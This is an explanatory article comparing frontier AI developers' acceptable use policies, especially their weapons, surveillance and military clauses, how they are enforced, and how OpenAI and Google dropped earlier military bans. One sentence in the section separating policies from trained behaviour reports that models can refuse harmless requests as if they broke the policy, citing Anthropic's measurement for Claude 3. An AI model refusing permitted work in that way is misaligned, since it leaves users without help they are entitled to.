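# Acceptable use policies for frontier AI models: their weapons and military clauses and how they are enforced

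## What an acceptable use policy is and whom it binds

An acceptable use policy, which many companies call a usage policy, is the part of an AI developer's terms that lists what users may not do with its models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their main competitors all publish one. The policies cover frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Most entries deal with everyday abuse such as fraud, harassment and malware. Some policies also restrict weapons work, surveillance or military use, and developers are now in open disputes with governments over those clauses.

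Acceptable use policies are older than AI. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) recounts that schools, employers, websites and cloud companies have long used them, and that some public libraries forbid patrons to make untraceable guns on the library's 3D printers. ("Foundation model" is the academic term for a large model that people can adapt to many tasks.) An AI developer's policy binds customers by contract. The developer writes the policy into its terms of service or the model's licence, so a customer who accepts the terms also accepts the policy and the developer's right to limit or close the account of anyone who breaks it.

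That makes the policy a private rule, which laws regulate only to a limited extent. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies to the EU's AI Office and to firms that build on the models. In voluntary commitments to the White House, leading companies agreed to report on appropriate and inappropriate uses. Klyman found that neither the Act nor the commitments require a company to enforce its policy or to ban anything in particular. China's 2023 rules on generative AI go further by requiring providers to warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law. Official Chinese guidance from February 2024 lists 31 risks that developers must guard against. The policies also depend on the law because they include catch-all bans on illegal use, so what they prohibit changes when the law does.

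An acceptable use policy is separate from the model's trained behaviour, though people often confuse the two. OpenAI, for example, publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should respond, and Usage Policies, which govern what users do. A user who has a model translate a harmless-looking document for a forbidden purpose has broken the policy, even though the model had no reason to refuse. A model can also refuse a harmless request as if it broke the policy, and Anthropic measured how often its Claude 3 models did this.

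In a statement of principles, a company says how it intends to act, and its customers promise nothing. The lists of "out-of-scope" uses in model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish alongside models, do not bind users either, since Klyman notes that model cards are not enforceable contracts. An acceptable use policy does bind the user. It is not a pledge to the public that the developer will never permit the listed uses, so the developer can rewrite the policy, or agree different terms with a particular customer, without breaking a promise to anyone.

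### From the developer to the end user

When someone opens an account directly with a developer, there are two parties and one set of terms. Large organisations often buy through intermediaries instead. Developers distribute their models through cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, platform and data companies such as Scale AI, Nvidia, Salesforce and Oracle, and smaller resellers. For example, a developer might license a model to a cloud provider, a software contractor might rent it from the provider and build it into an analysis tool, and an analyst in a government ministry might use the tool.

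The developer and the cloud provider negotiate a contract in which the developer agrees to supply the model and the cloud provider agrees to pay for it and follow any agreed limits on use. Those limits can differ from the published policy. Such contracts often include use restrictions, according to Klyman, but it is unclear how far they alter the public policy because the contracts are private.

The contractor's agreement is with the cloud provider. In it, the contractor promises to follow the provider's own rules (Amazon, for example, has both a general acceptable use policy and a separate responsible AI policy) and, if the provider's terms require it, the developer's policy too. The contractor may owe this promise only to the provider, and whether the developer can enforce it directly depends on how the terms are worded.

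The ministry has a contract with the software contractor, and the analyst has at most clicked through the contractor's terms of use. The analyst has promised the developer nothing and may not know which company built the model. The developer's restriction therefore reaches the analyst only if every contract in between includes it without weakening it.

Developers often rely on the firms that deploy their models to tell them how the models are used, and often those firms don't. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of an annual scorecard of AI companies, reports that IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, said they lack information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what. Without that information, a developer would struggle to notice a breach by an end user, let alone prove one.

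Developers can enforce their rules in five ways. They can train a model to refuse forbidden requests. They can run automated safeguards, chiefly classifiers, which are systems that score prompts or outputs for signs of forbidden use. The industry calls the combination of these safeguards, filters and monitoring a safety stack. Developers can also act against accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists warnings, suspension and termination as possible responses to a breach. They can enforce the contract by ending the agreement or suing. Finally, they can refuse to sell to a particular buyer or on the terms that the buyer wants.

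These means differ in how far along the chain they work. Training affects the model's behavior wherever it runs. Account action works only against people who hold accounts with the developer. The analyst in the example has no such account, so the developer would have to ask the cloud provider to cut off the contractor, and the contractor's other customers might lose service along with the ministry. Refusal to sell works only before the developer has supplied the model.

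### Hosted services and downloadable models

All of this assumes a hosted service, in which the model stays on servers run by the developer or a partner and users send it requests. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or "weights", of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's servers. The developer then has no account to close. Instead it issues a licence with the files, which grants permission to use, change and share them, sometimes on conditions.

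Some developers make the use policy one of those conditions. Meta did so with its Llama models, and by 2024 more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, carried the Llama 2 licence and its restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. It found an explicit licence on 85% of them but an acceptable use policy on only 21.2%. About 61% used permissive open-source licences designed for ordinary software, mostly Apache 2.0 and MIT.

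Permissive licences are hard to combine with use restrictions. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use, modify and redistribute without requiring the recipient to accept anything. A developer that releases a model under Apache 2.0 and then posts a list of forbidden uses on its website is trying to take back some of the permission it gave in the licence. Chae and colleagues argue that the licence will often prevail. Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, are the clearest example of the problem. Alibaba has announced a usage policy for them, but neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it, so someone who downloads a Qwen model may never learn that the policy exists.

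Even a well-drafted licence does not let the developer see how its model is used, since the files may be running on a machine it has no connection to. The licence can still have some effect, because most companies are not bad actors, and a large firm with a legal department may well avoid a prohibited use even when nobody is watching. An armed group or a hostile intelligence service has no such reason to comply.

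### What developers disclose about their policies

The fullest survey of these policies, a 2024 paper by Klyman, is now more than two years old. Klyman went line by line through the policies of 30 developers, 19 of them headquartered in the United States, and found 127 distinct kinds of forbidden use. Anthropic's policy banned 69 of them, OpenAI's and Cohere's 46 each, and Writer's 14. Misinformation and harassment were the most common, each banned in 26 of the 30 policies.

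Only seven policies explicitly restricted weapons, and seven explicitly restricted surveillance. Klyman recorded a restriction only where the wording was explicit, so a general ban on violence or illegal activity would not have counted as a weapons restriction, although a developer could use it against some weapons work. Explicit weapons clauses were the exception among AI developers in the spring of 2024, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all had one.

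Developers disclosed much less about enforcement. The shorter web version of Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* drew on the 2023 edition of the transparency index from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which scored 10 leading developers. All 10 disclosed which uses they permitted and prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced those rules, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

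The index no longer shows whether those two figures have changed. Its 2025 edition, published that December, kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged. It dropped the indicators on justifications and appeals and added others on how often companies enforce their policies and whether the rules vary by region.

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies in 2025, and the average for acceptable use policies was 69%, one of the best results for any topic. That average overstates how much the companies disclose beyond the basics. Every company earned the two easiest of the five points, for stating who may use the model and for what. The other three points were for disclosing how they enforce the policy, how often they do so, and whether it differs by region, and the companies earned 19 of the 39 available, or about half. Anthropic earned all three, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and three others earned one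 each, and Meta earned none. The scoring was also generous in places, as a company could earn the point for enforcement statistics by reporting that it did not enforce its policy at all.

Anthropic gained that point by giving numbers. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records 690,000 banned accounts, 35,000 appeals and 1,000 reversals, so about 3% of appeals succeeded. Anthropic later reported 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025 alone. These totals are evidence that the company enforces its terms at scale, but they don't show how it treats a weapons maker or an army, since nearly all the accounts could belong to spammers or to people in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve.

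OpenAI has moved the other way. In 2024 it described a system of human reviewers and automated detection that could lead to a warning, a temporary suspension or a ban. Wan and colleagues found that the corresponding 2025 document, for its o3 model, had little on enforcement beyond a statement that the model can decline to generate an image. Elsewhere in its submission, which Stanford CRFM published as the *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the company did mention live monitoring for high-risk prompts and "targeted account-level enforcement". It did not answer the question about how it reports incidents of misuse.

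The wider trend is towards less public disclosure. In 2025, 30% of the companies approached for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices*, a review of 13 organisations, describes voluntary commitments and recent laws as increasingly concerned with private disclosure.

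### When the customer is a state

Nearly everything about an acceptable use policy depends on the developer being the stronger party, since it writes the terms, runs the servers and can cut off users who break the rules. That power supports a ban on helping someone build a bomb, but a clause about military use may have to be enforced against a defence ministry, over which the developer doesn't have the same power.

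A ban on illegal use is an outside constraint on an ordinary user, but a defence ministry belongs to the state that makes the law. Although the ministry cannot pass statutes on its own, its government can propose them, issue orders under them and, at least until a court intervenes, decide what they allow. This is why the "any lawful use" term matters so much. This contract clause lets a government use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the supplier. The case for it is that elected officials and courts answer to the public for the use of force, and a software vendor does not. The case against it is that the law may be slow to deal with what a new technology makes possible, and that the developer may know better than its customer where the model is unreliable.

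The customer may also control the network. Militaries do much of their sensitive work on classified networks, which are government computer systems for secret information, open only to people with clearance and access. A developer that normally monitors its own servers for misuse may see little or nothing on these networks. Closing an account may also be harder when the government runs the machines.

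Finally, some customers may be bound by terms other than the published ones. In the version of its policy that the Stanford team scored in 2025, Anthropic reserved the right to sign contracts with certain governments that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities", provided that it judged the restrictions and safeguards adequate. A government exception is a set of terms that lets a named government customer do things the published policy forbids. Outsiders have few ways of finding out what such contracts contain. The index team asked OpenAI for its five largest government contracts, and OpenAI disclosed none. Klyman had warned in 2024 that the company and its client would know what they had agreed, while regulators and the public might assume that the published policy was the whole agreement.

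## What the weapons, surveillance and military clauses forbid

The published policy applies to every customer that has not negotiated different terms, so its exact wording matters. OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their policies in the autumn of 2026. Most of their competitors' policies are shorter, and only two of the six compared here, Mistral's and Meta's, mention military use.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

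OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, has one line on weapons. It bars customers from using the company's services for "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE". (CBRNE is CBRN plus explosives.) The previous version, *Usage policies* (2025), had the same line. Another line bars use for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". The policy never uses the word "military", so an army needs approval only because most of what armies do counts as national security, a term OpenAI doesn't define.

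The approval rule forbids nothing outright, and the weapons clause is less absolute than it looks, because OpenAI may grant a partner exceptions to "certain restrictions" and does not list which ones. It considers the partner, the intended use and the safeguards in place, and any exception covers only that partner and that use. Even for approved customers, OpenAI rules out mass domestic surveillance, decisions on the use of force without appropriate human judgment, and attempts to evade legal oversight. It sets out these limits in a separate document on national security partnerships, to which it refers those customers.

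Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is far more detailed. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms and tracks changes to them. Anthropic bars users from developing, producing, modifying, designing or testing weapons and explosives. It also bars them from mounting weapons on drones or other vehicles, and from writing or running software that operates weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". (Fire control is the aiming and firing of a weapon.) The policy's CBRN entries also cover precursors, delivery mechanisms, the enrichment of nuclear material, and any work that makes a biological or chemical agent deadlier, easier to spread or harder to treat.

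OpenAI bars weapons procurement without qualification, while Anthropic bars only illegal purchases and transfers and the evasion of controls such as export licences. A defence ministry that wants help comparing bids for rifles could use Claude under the public terms but would need OpenAI's permission to use ChatGPT.

Anthropic has no general rule against military customers. It states that its prohibitions do not shut out "any particular industry or line of business", as long as what the customer does with the models complies. A missile manufacturer may therefore use Claude for accounting, but not for work on its missiles.

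The nearest thing to a military clause in Anthropic's policy is the phrase "battlefield management" in the part on surveillance. Anthropic forbids users to target or track a person, or the person's property, without consent, and lists battlefield management as an example, alongside facial recognition and predictive policing. The term usually means software that shows commanders where friendly and enemy forces are and helps them direct their own. Because it appears only as an example of tracking people without consent, its scope is unclear. It plainly covers a system that follows enemy soldiers, but it may not cover one that tracks only an army's own fuel trucks with the drivers' agreement.

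Anthropic's restrictions on policing are also broader than OpenAI's. OpenAI forbids predicting whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling", which leaves room for a system that also uses other evidence. Anthropic's ban on predictive policing has no such qualification. OpenAI requires human review before anyone automates a high-stakes law enforcement action. Anthropic forbids using its models even to suggest whether to investigate, charge or arrest someone, so human review doesn't make the use acceptable. It does allow aggregated or anonymised analysis, and legal research by police and courts. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), a note on the previous version of the policy, Anthropic said it also supported "appropriate back-office and analytical use cases" in law enforcement.

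### Google, SpaceXSI, Mistral and Meta

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) mentions neither weapons nor armed forces. Google last changed it on December 17, 2024, a date that ConductAtlas' archive record, *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, still gave in October 2026. The policy has general bans on violence, terrorism and illegal activity, and a short ban on content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent". Google may make exceptions where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harms, a standard loose enough to allow many government uses. Google's cloud customers have a separate policy, and the version issued in February (Google Cloud, 2026), since replaced, had no weapons or military clause either.

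xAI, the maker of the Grok models, now publishes its policy under the name SpaceXSI. In the text effective August 14, SpaceXSI (2026) bans the development of "bioweapons, chemical weapons, or weapons of mass destruction". It also bans espionage, in a list of abuses that includes hacking and spamming. Conventional weapons and the military do not come up. The company does forbid "critically harming" human life and destroying property, without explaining whether it means to include what soldiers lawfully do in war.

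The French developer Mistral explicitly names the military. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) forbids users from generating content related to activities with a high risk of physical harm, "such as weapons development, military and warfare". ConductAtlas recorded the same wording in May 2026, and its later records show only small revisions. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy* (2026), which records the June revision, lists a new product name and changes to how Mistral handles reports of violations. The September record shows only new navigation and language options.

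Mistral's policy appears to have the strictest wording of all, but it does not cover Mistral's open-source models or products that run on a customer's or partner's infrastructure. A defence ministry that runs Mistral's models on its own servers is therefore outside the policy. SpaceWar reported in May 2026 that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had guaranteed "total sovereignty over weapons operation". The published policy does not contradict that guarantee for customers who host the models themselves.

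Meta is the other developer that names the military, in the licence terms for its downloadable Llama models. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids activities "that present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals". Examples include uses related to the military, warfare, nuclear industries, espionage and anything subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US export rules for military goods. Meta used the same wording for Llama 3. The clause also applies to people who rent the models from at least one cloud provider, Microsoft, which repeats it almost word for word in its own customer terms and requires customers not to let others break it.

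| Text | Date of current version | Conventional weapons | Military use | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 20, 2026 | Barred, including procurement | Not named; national security purposes need approval | Monitoring or profiling barred without the person's authorisation; police use needs approval |
| Anthropic | November 12, 2026 | Barred, with a detailed list | Only "battlefield management" | Tracking barred without consent, including by police |
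| Google | December 17, 2024 | Not named | Not named | Tracking barred without consent |
| SpaceXSI | August 14, 2026 | Not named | Not named | Espionage, stalking and privacy violations barred |
| Mistral AI | June 11, 2026 | "Weapons development" barred | Named | General privacy clause |
| Meta (Llama 4) | 2025 | Guns and ITAR-controlled items barred | Named | Espionage barred |

### The licences on downloadable models

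Meta has not carried the Llama clause over to its newest open-weight release. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that on August 10, 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model meant to run on users' own machines, under the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence lists no forbidden uses, so a company writing military software can choose Glimmer over Llama 4 to avoid the military clause. The old restriction still applies to the Llama models. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), calling the new licence "clean" and the old Llama ones "janky". Many developers share that view because custom conditions make a model harder to build on.

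Apache 2.0 and MIT leave out such restrictions, which would disqualify them as open-source licences. The Open Source Initiative, which approves licences as open source, does not accept one that discriminates against a field of endeavour, as Chae and colleagues point out. Warfare is such a field, so a developer that writes a military ban into its licence gives up the open-source label and some of the goodwill that an open release earns. In Chae and colleagues' sample of 500 popular models, 17.8% had a custom licence with use restrictions.

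DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has used both kinds of licence. The licence for its V3 model, released in December 2024, listed forbidden uses that included military use "in any way". A month later, DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which has no such list. DeepSeek also publishes distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. Chae and colleagues found that these carry both the MIT licence and the terms of the base model. A distilled model built on Llama is therefore subject to Meta's military clause, while one built on an Apache-licensed model has no such restriction.

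Most of Alibaba's Qwen models are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict military use or include Alibaba's usage policy. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released its Kimi K2 model in 2025 under a modified MIT licence. The only added condition is that very large commercial users display the model's name.

### Clauses about users, purposes and activities

A clause can pick out a kind of user, a purpose or an activity. The choice decides what gets past it.

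A clause about users could, for example, deny accounts to armed forces, though none of the six texts does that to a state's military. Anthropic's ban on material support for violent extremist organisations is a rule of this kind, because it depends on who receives the help. Such rules are attractive because a developer with a direct contract knows who signed it. But a ban on armies would stop a military hospital from summarising medical research and still let a private firm design the army's missiles. It would also miss intelligence agencies, armed police and mercenaries unless the developer listed them too.

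OpenAI's approval rule depends on the purpose of the use, and the most natural reading of "military" and "warfare" in the Mistral and Llama texts is that they do too. A purpose clause covers the private missile designer, but a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. A commodity trader and a naval planner could both ask a model to count the ships in the same satellite photograph of a harbour, and the answer would be the same. The developer has to rely on customers to declare what they are doing, which puts the burden on the honest ones. Purposes can also be interpreted broadly. Governments have described border control, vaccine supply and chip factories as matters of national security, and OpenAI's policy contains no definition that would settle whether they are.

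Anthropic's weapons list mostly bans activities. Clauses of this kind suit automated enforcement best, because a request for fire-control code looks much the same whoever sends it. But they omit nearly everything an army does other than handle weapons. An officer could ask Claude to plan the fuel supply for an armoured advance and draft the orders for it without breaking any rule on the list. Anthropic's general ban on facilitating violence might apply, but if it covered ordinary military operations, much of the detailed weapons list would be unnecessary.

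Activity clauses can also be too broad. Read literally, Anthropic's ban on developing explosives covers a quarrying company that designs a blasting charge, and OpenAI's ban on weapons "use" covers a hunter who asks for advice on adjusting a rifle sight. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is likely to close an account over such uses, so the boundary in practice depends on how staff and classifiers apply the clauses.

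Clauses that mix the approaches are the hardest to interpret. Meta's clause forbids activities that risk death or injury and gives "military" as an example. It could forbid every military use, because Meta classes them all as dangerous, or only the military uses that are in fact dangerous. Mistral's wording has the same ambiguity. It also lists its military clause among examples of illegal activities, which leaves unclear whether the clause covers legal military activity, as most military activity is.

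### Five test cases

The table applies the six texts to five uses. It assumes that the customer has no government exception and, for Mistral, uses Mistral's own platform. "Needs approval" means that OpenAI forbids the use unless it has given approval. "No clear answer" means that a reasonable lawyer could argue either side from the wording.

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceXSI | Mistral AI | Meta (Llama 4) |
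|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army payroll software | No clear answer | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | No clear answer | No clear answer |
| Summaries of intelligence reports | Needs approval | No clear answer | No clear answer | No clear answer | No clear answer | Probably barred |
| Ranking of targets for attack | Needs approval | Barred | No clear answer | No clear answer | Barred | Barred |
| Control software for an armed drone | Needs approval | Barred | No clear answer | No clear answer | Barred | Barred |
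| Police analysis of purchased location data | Needs approval | Barred | Probably barred | No clear answer | No clear answer | No clear answer |

Three of the developers clearly allow their models to be used for army payroll. Under Anthropic's policy, if the model recommended changes to individual soldiers' pay, a qualified person would have to review each recommendation and the soldiers would have to know that AI was involved. Software that only applies a fixed pay table is exempt from this rule. Whether OpenAI allows payroll use depends on whether paying soldiers is a "national security purpose". For Mistral and Meta, it depends on whether a harmless use by an army still counts as "military".

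The policies give the least guidance on intelligence summaries, except for OpenAI's, which names intelligence purposes and requires approval for them. Under Anthropic's and Google's policies, whether a summary is allowed depends on what is in the reports. Summarizing reports about a foreign grain harvest breaks no clause, but a summary that follows a named commander's movements looks like tracking a person without consent. SpaceXSI and Meta both forbid espionage. Meta's ban is wider because it covers any use "related to" espionage, which seems to include reading spies' reports.

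Ranking targets comes closer to the use of force, although a person still decides whether to fire. Anthropic bars software for targeting, and tracking the people ranked would probably break its surveillance clause as well. OpenAI, however, writes in its principles for national security partnerships that targeting-related uses by approved customers are "not categorically disallowed". It promises closer scrutiny of systems that automate substantial parts of the process, and considers how near the system is to the use of force and whether people can effectively manage it.

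Google's and SpaceXSI's policies forbid violence or harm in general terms, leaving open whether they forbid lawful military force. It is unclear whether a lawful air strike counts as "violence" under Google's policy. The February version of the Google Cloud policy lists violence as a form of illegal activity, which gives some support to the view that it does not. SpaceXSI's policy is harder to reconcile with such a strike, because an air strike critically harms human life and the policy makes no exception for lawful force.

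SpaceXSI's customers have a better argument that the armed drone is allowed. The company specifically forbids developing biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons, and lawyers often infer that anything missing from a specific list is permitted. Anthropic's customers can't argue this, because its list includes both arming a drone and writing its fire-control software. Meta's clause covers the drone in two ways, through the word "military" and through ITAR, which covers armed drones.

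OpenAI's documents differ on drones. *Our agreement with the Department of War* names as a red line any use of OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Under the company's more permissive partnership principles, appropriate human judgment does not require "a human decision on every discrete system action", but people must make informed decisions about the conditions of deployment, such as the type of target, the area and the length of time. A drone that selects and engages targets within limits set by a human could meet that standard, but it would still be an autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense because it needs no further human action once activated.

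The last case is police buying location records that data brokers collect from phone apps, which forces in the United States have sometimes done without a warrant. Anthropic's clause closely fits this case because it bars tracking people's movements without consent "through analysis of previously collected data" and names monitoring in police investigations. A force could argue that phone owners consented by accepting an app's terms. But Anthropic's examples of consent are services that people chose for themselves, such as fraud checks on a bank account, and somebody who installed a weather app has not obviously agreed to police tracking. Google's shorter clause seems to forbid this too, unless the company decides that the public benefit justifies an exception.

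OpenAI would have to approve the police project first, and its definition of mass domestic surveillance gives only partial guidance on whether it should. OpenAI prohibits "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring. If the purchase is legal and the force has an internal policy on the data, the force can argue that the work is authorised and constrained, even when the records cover a whole city. Anthropic's wording would give more protection against bulk purchases of this kind, because it does not depend on whether the police have legal authority.

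### Agreement on CBRN weapons, dispute over conventional ones

Four of the six texts address some or all CBRN weapons specifically, Mistral's covers them through its ban on weapons development, and Google relies on its general bans on violence and illegal activity. Meta's reference to "nuclear industries or applications" would include a civilian power station, while Anthropic's nuclear terms cover only nuclear weapons and the technology critical to them. Still, developers agree more closely on CBRN weapons than on any other kind. Chae and colleagues found CBRN terms in 256 of the 500 model cards they searched, second only to terms about information security. A keyword in a model card is weak evidence of a rule, but it shows that the subject is a routine concern.

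Much of the agreement among the policies comes from the law. Almost every state has joined the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and national laws make work on them a crime. Meta's clause cites two American examples, the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 and the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997. A developer that bans this work loses no lawful business. The law explains the bans on nuclear weapons work less well, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers, though those five have strong reasons to stop anyone else from getting nuclear weapons.

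Governments and developers also fear the same offender, a small group that uses a model to make up for expertise it lacks. Defence ministries do not object when a developer blocks a request for help with making a pathogen more transmissible. The content of such a request is dangerous whoever sends it, so an activity clause suits it well.

Conventional weapons are different on each of these points. Companies make them legally, armies use them legally, and the customers who want help with them include the developers' own governments. OpenAI argues for supplying those governments on the grounds that accountable institutions should decide how states use AI, rather than "a small group of private actors", and that democracies should not go without tools their adversaries have. That is a serious argument for making exceptions, but a weaker one for dropping the public ban, because the public terms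 also cover strangers who sign up online, and a developer cannot tell from a sign-up whether drone software is for an allied army or a militia.

OpenAI and Anthropic both ban weapons work by default but reserve the right to agree other terms with governments. They disagree with officials and with each other about what should remain forbidden under those terms. Anthropic tried to stop the US government from using its systems for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, as SpaceWar recounts, while staff at Google DeepMind protested against the sale of their technology to Israeli and US forces. Mensch, of Mistral, takes the opposite view from Anthropic. He says a supplier's responsibility is "to choose who we work with", and the customer then has control of its weapons. His approach in effect restricts who may use the technology but not what they do with it, whereas Anthropic's published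 policy accepts users from any industry and restricts what they may do.

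## How OpenAI and Google withdrew their military bans

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI had a military clause much like the ones Mistral and Meta have now. It banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among the examples. In the version it posted that day, OpenAI told users not to "use our service to harm yourself or others". It kept weapons as an example, worded as "develop or use weapons", but removed "military and warfare".

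OpenAI's changelog said the update made the policies "clearer" and added "more service-specific guidance", but did not mention the removal of the ban on "military and warfare" uses. Two days later, The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* reported the deletion. Few people had noticed it before then, according to The Information.

### OpenAI's reason and the critics' reading

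OpenAI gave two explanations within a few days. Its spokesperson Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, such as "Don't harm others". Felix said the rule against developing or using weapons applied to armies too, but would not say whether the harm clause ruled out all military use. In a later email, which The Intercept added to its story on January 16, Felix said OpenAI also wanted to pursue some national security work. He cited a plan for cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

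Army Technology reported the second explanation in more detail. OpenAI was already working with DARPA on tools to secure open-source software used in critical infrastructure, and was unsure whether the old policy's ban on "military" uses ruled this out. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, made a similar point at Davos. NBC San Diego quoted her as calling the old rule "essentially a blanket prohibition on military".

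The old clause did create a problem for OpenAI's work with DARPA because, like Meta's and Mistral's, it left unclear whether a harmless project for a military agency was allowed. OpenAI could have fixed this with one sentence permitting defensive cybersecurity, but it instead lifted the restriction on every military use that didn't involve weapons or harm. The old wording also hadn't stopped the DARPA work, since OpenAI joined the agency's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2023, while the ban was in force. The Intercept also found custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform that suggested US military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork.

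Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers on such risks, thought the company had replaced a standard based on safety with one based on legality. Khlaaf pointed out that much weapons and military work is lawful, and that language models are biased and make things up, which could lead to more civilian deaths in war. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, expected the narrower wording to let OpenAI support the infrastructure of war, such as command and control, as long as it avoided weapons "narrowly defined". Fox Walker, an analyst at the research company GlobalData, was less worried, telling Army Technology's sister site that AI could help military leaders in many harmless ways, including budgeting, but also expected the change to increase the use of AI in defence.

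### What OpenAI did next

Suchman's prediction has proved the most accurate. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American maker of drones and military software, to improve systems that detect, assess and respond to hostile drones. OpenAI described the work as defensive and consistent with its policies. "Defensive" is a fair description of the aim, but a system for bringing down drones is hard to distinguish from a weapon, and OpenAI had said eleven months earlier that its weapons rule also applied to the military.

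In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million for prototypes in warfighting and administration. OpenAI's own examples were mild, such as health care for service members and the analysis of purchasing data. It said every use had to comply with its policies, which by then had no military clause.

Khlaaf's point about legality looks stronger now than it did in 2024. *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reproduces contract language that allows the department to use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", subject to oversight protocols and some limits on autonomous weapons.

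OpenAI never dropped its public ban on weapons, and it widened the ban in October 2025. The same revision brought national security back into the policy as a use that needs OpenAI's approval.

| In force from | Weapons | Military and national security | OpenAI's changelog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 10, 2024 | "Weapons development" barred | "Military and warfare" barred | |
| January 10, 2024 | "Develop or use weapons" barred | Military no longer named | "Clearer", with more guidance for each service |
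| October 29, 2025 | Development, procurement and use barred | National security and intelligence uses need approval | "Universal set of policies" across products |
| November 20, 2026 | Unchanged | Law enforcement added to the approval rule | National security principles and approval requirements named |

In under three years, OpenAI went from banning military use to deciding on it case by case. It is impossible to tell whether the January 2024 edit caused any of the later deals, because OpenAI could have kept the ban and granted private exceptions. With the edit, the company did avoid publicly banning military use while selling to the Pentagon.

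### Google's pledge

Google's restriction was a promise about what Google itself would build. Google made it in response to staff protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which its software identified vehicles, buildings and people in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, quoted in Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. Management had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories answered that once Google had delivered it, the military could easily use it to help with those tasks. They asked Google to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that dozens of workers resigned the following month.

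Google let the contract run out instead of cancelling it. Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel. Under the usual federal procurement rules, a contractor must keep working while a dispute is pending, and stopping work would have hurt Google's record when it bid for later contracts. AP reported that Google published its AI Principles on June 7, only days after confirming that it would not renew the contract.

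In those principles, Google listed four kinds of application that it would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

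This was less than the staff had asked for. Pichai said in the same post that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment, and was willing to adapt its approach over time. Greene (2018) told customers in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* that the company would give up "certain types of government contracts". Trope records that over the next three years Google won work on detecting corrosion on Navy vessels, maintaining Air Force aircraft and supplying cloud services to the CIA.

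Staff at DeepMind, the AI lab Google bought in 2014, believed they had an older and broader promise. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner quotes the lab's co-founder Demis Hassabis as saying that the terms of the sale ruled out any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. In 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind workers signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts. TIME reported that they considered the contracts a breach of Google's own AI rules.

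Google replaced the principles on February 4, 2025. *Responsible AI*, a Google post that Hassabis co-wrote, gave several reasons. AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had published common frameworks since 2018. Google also argued that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies that share their values should work with governments on AI that "supports national security".

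Google kept two of the four commitments in a softer form. It still promises to weigh benefits against risks and to "stay consistent with" international law and human rights. It dropped the commitments on weapons and surveillance, and the post mentions neither subject.

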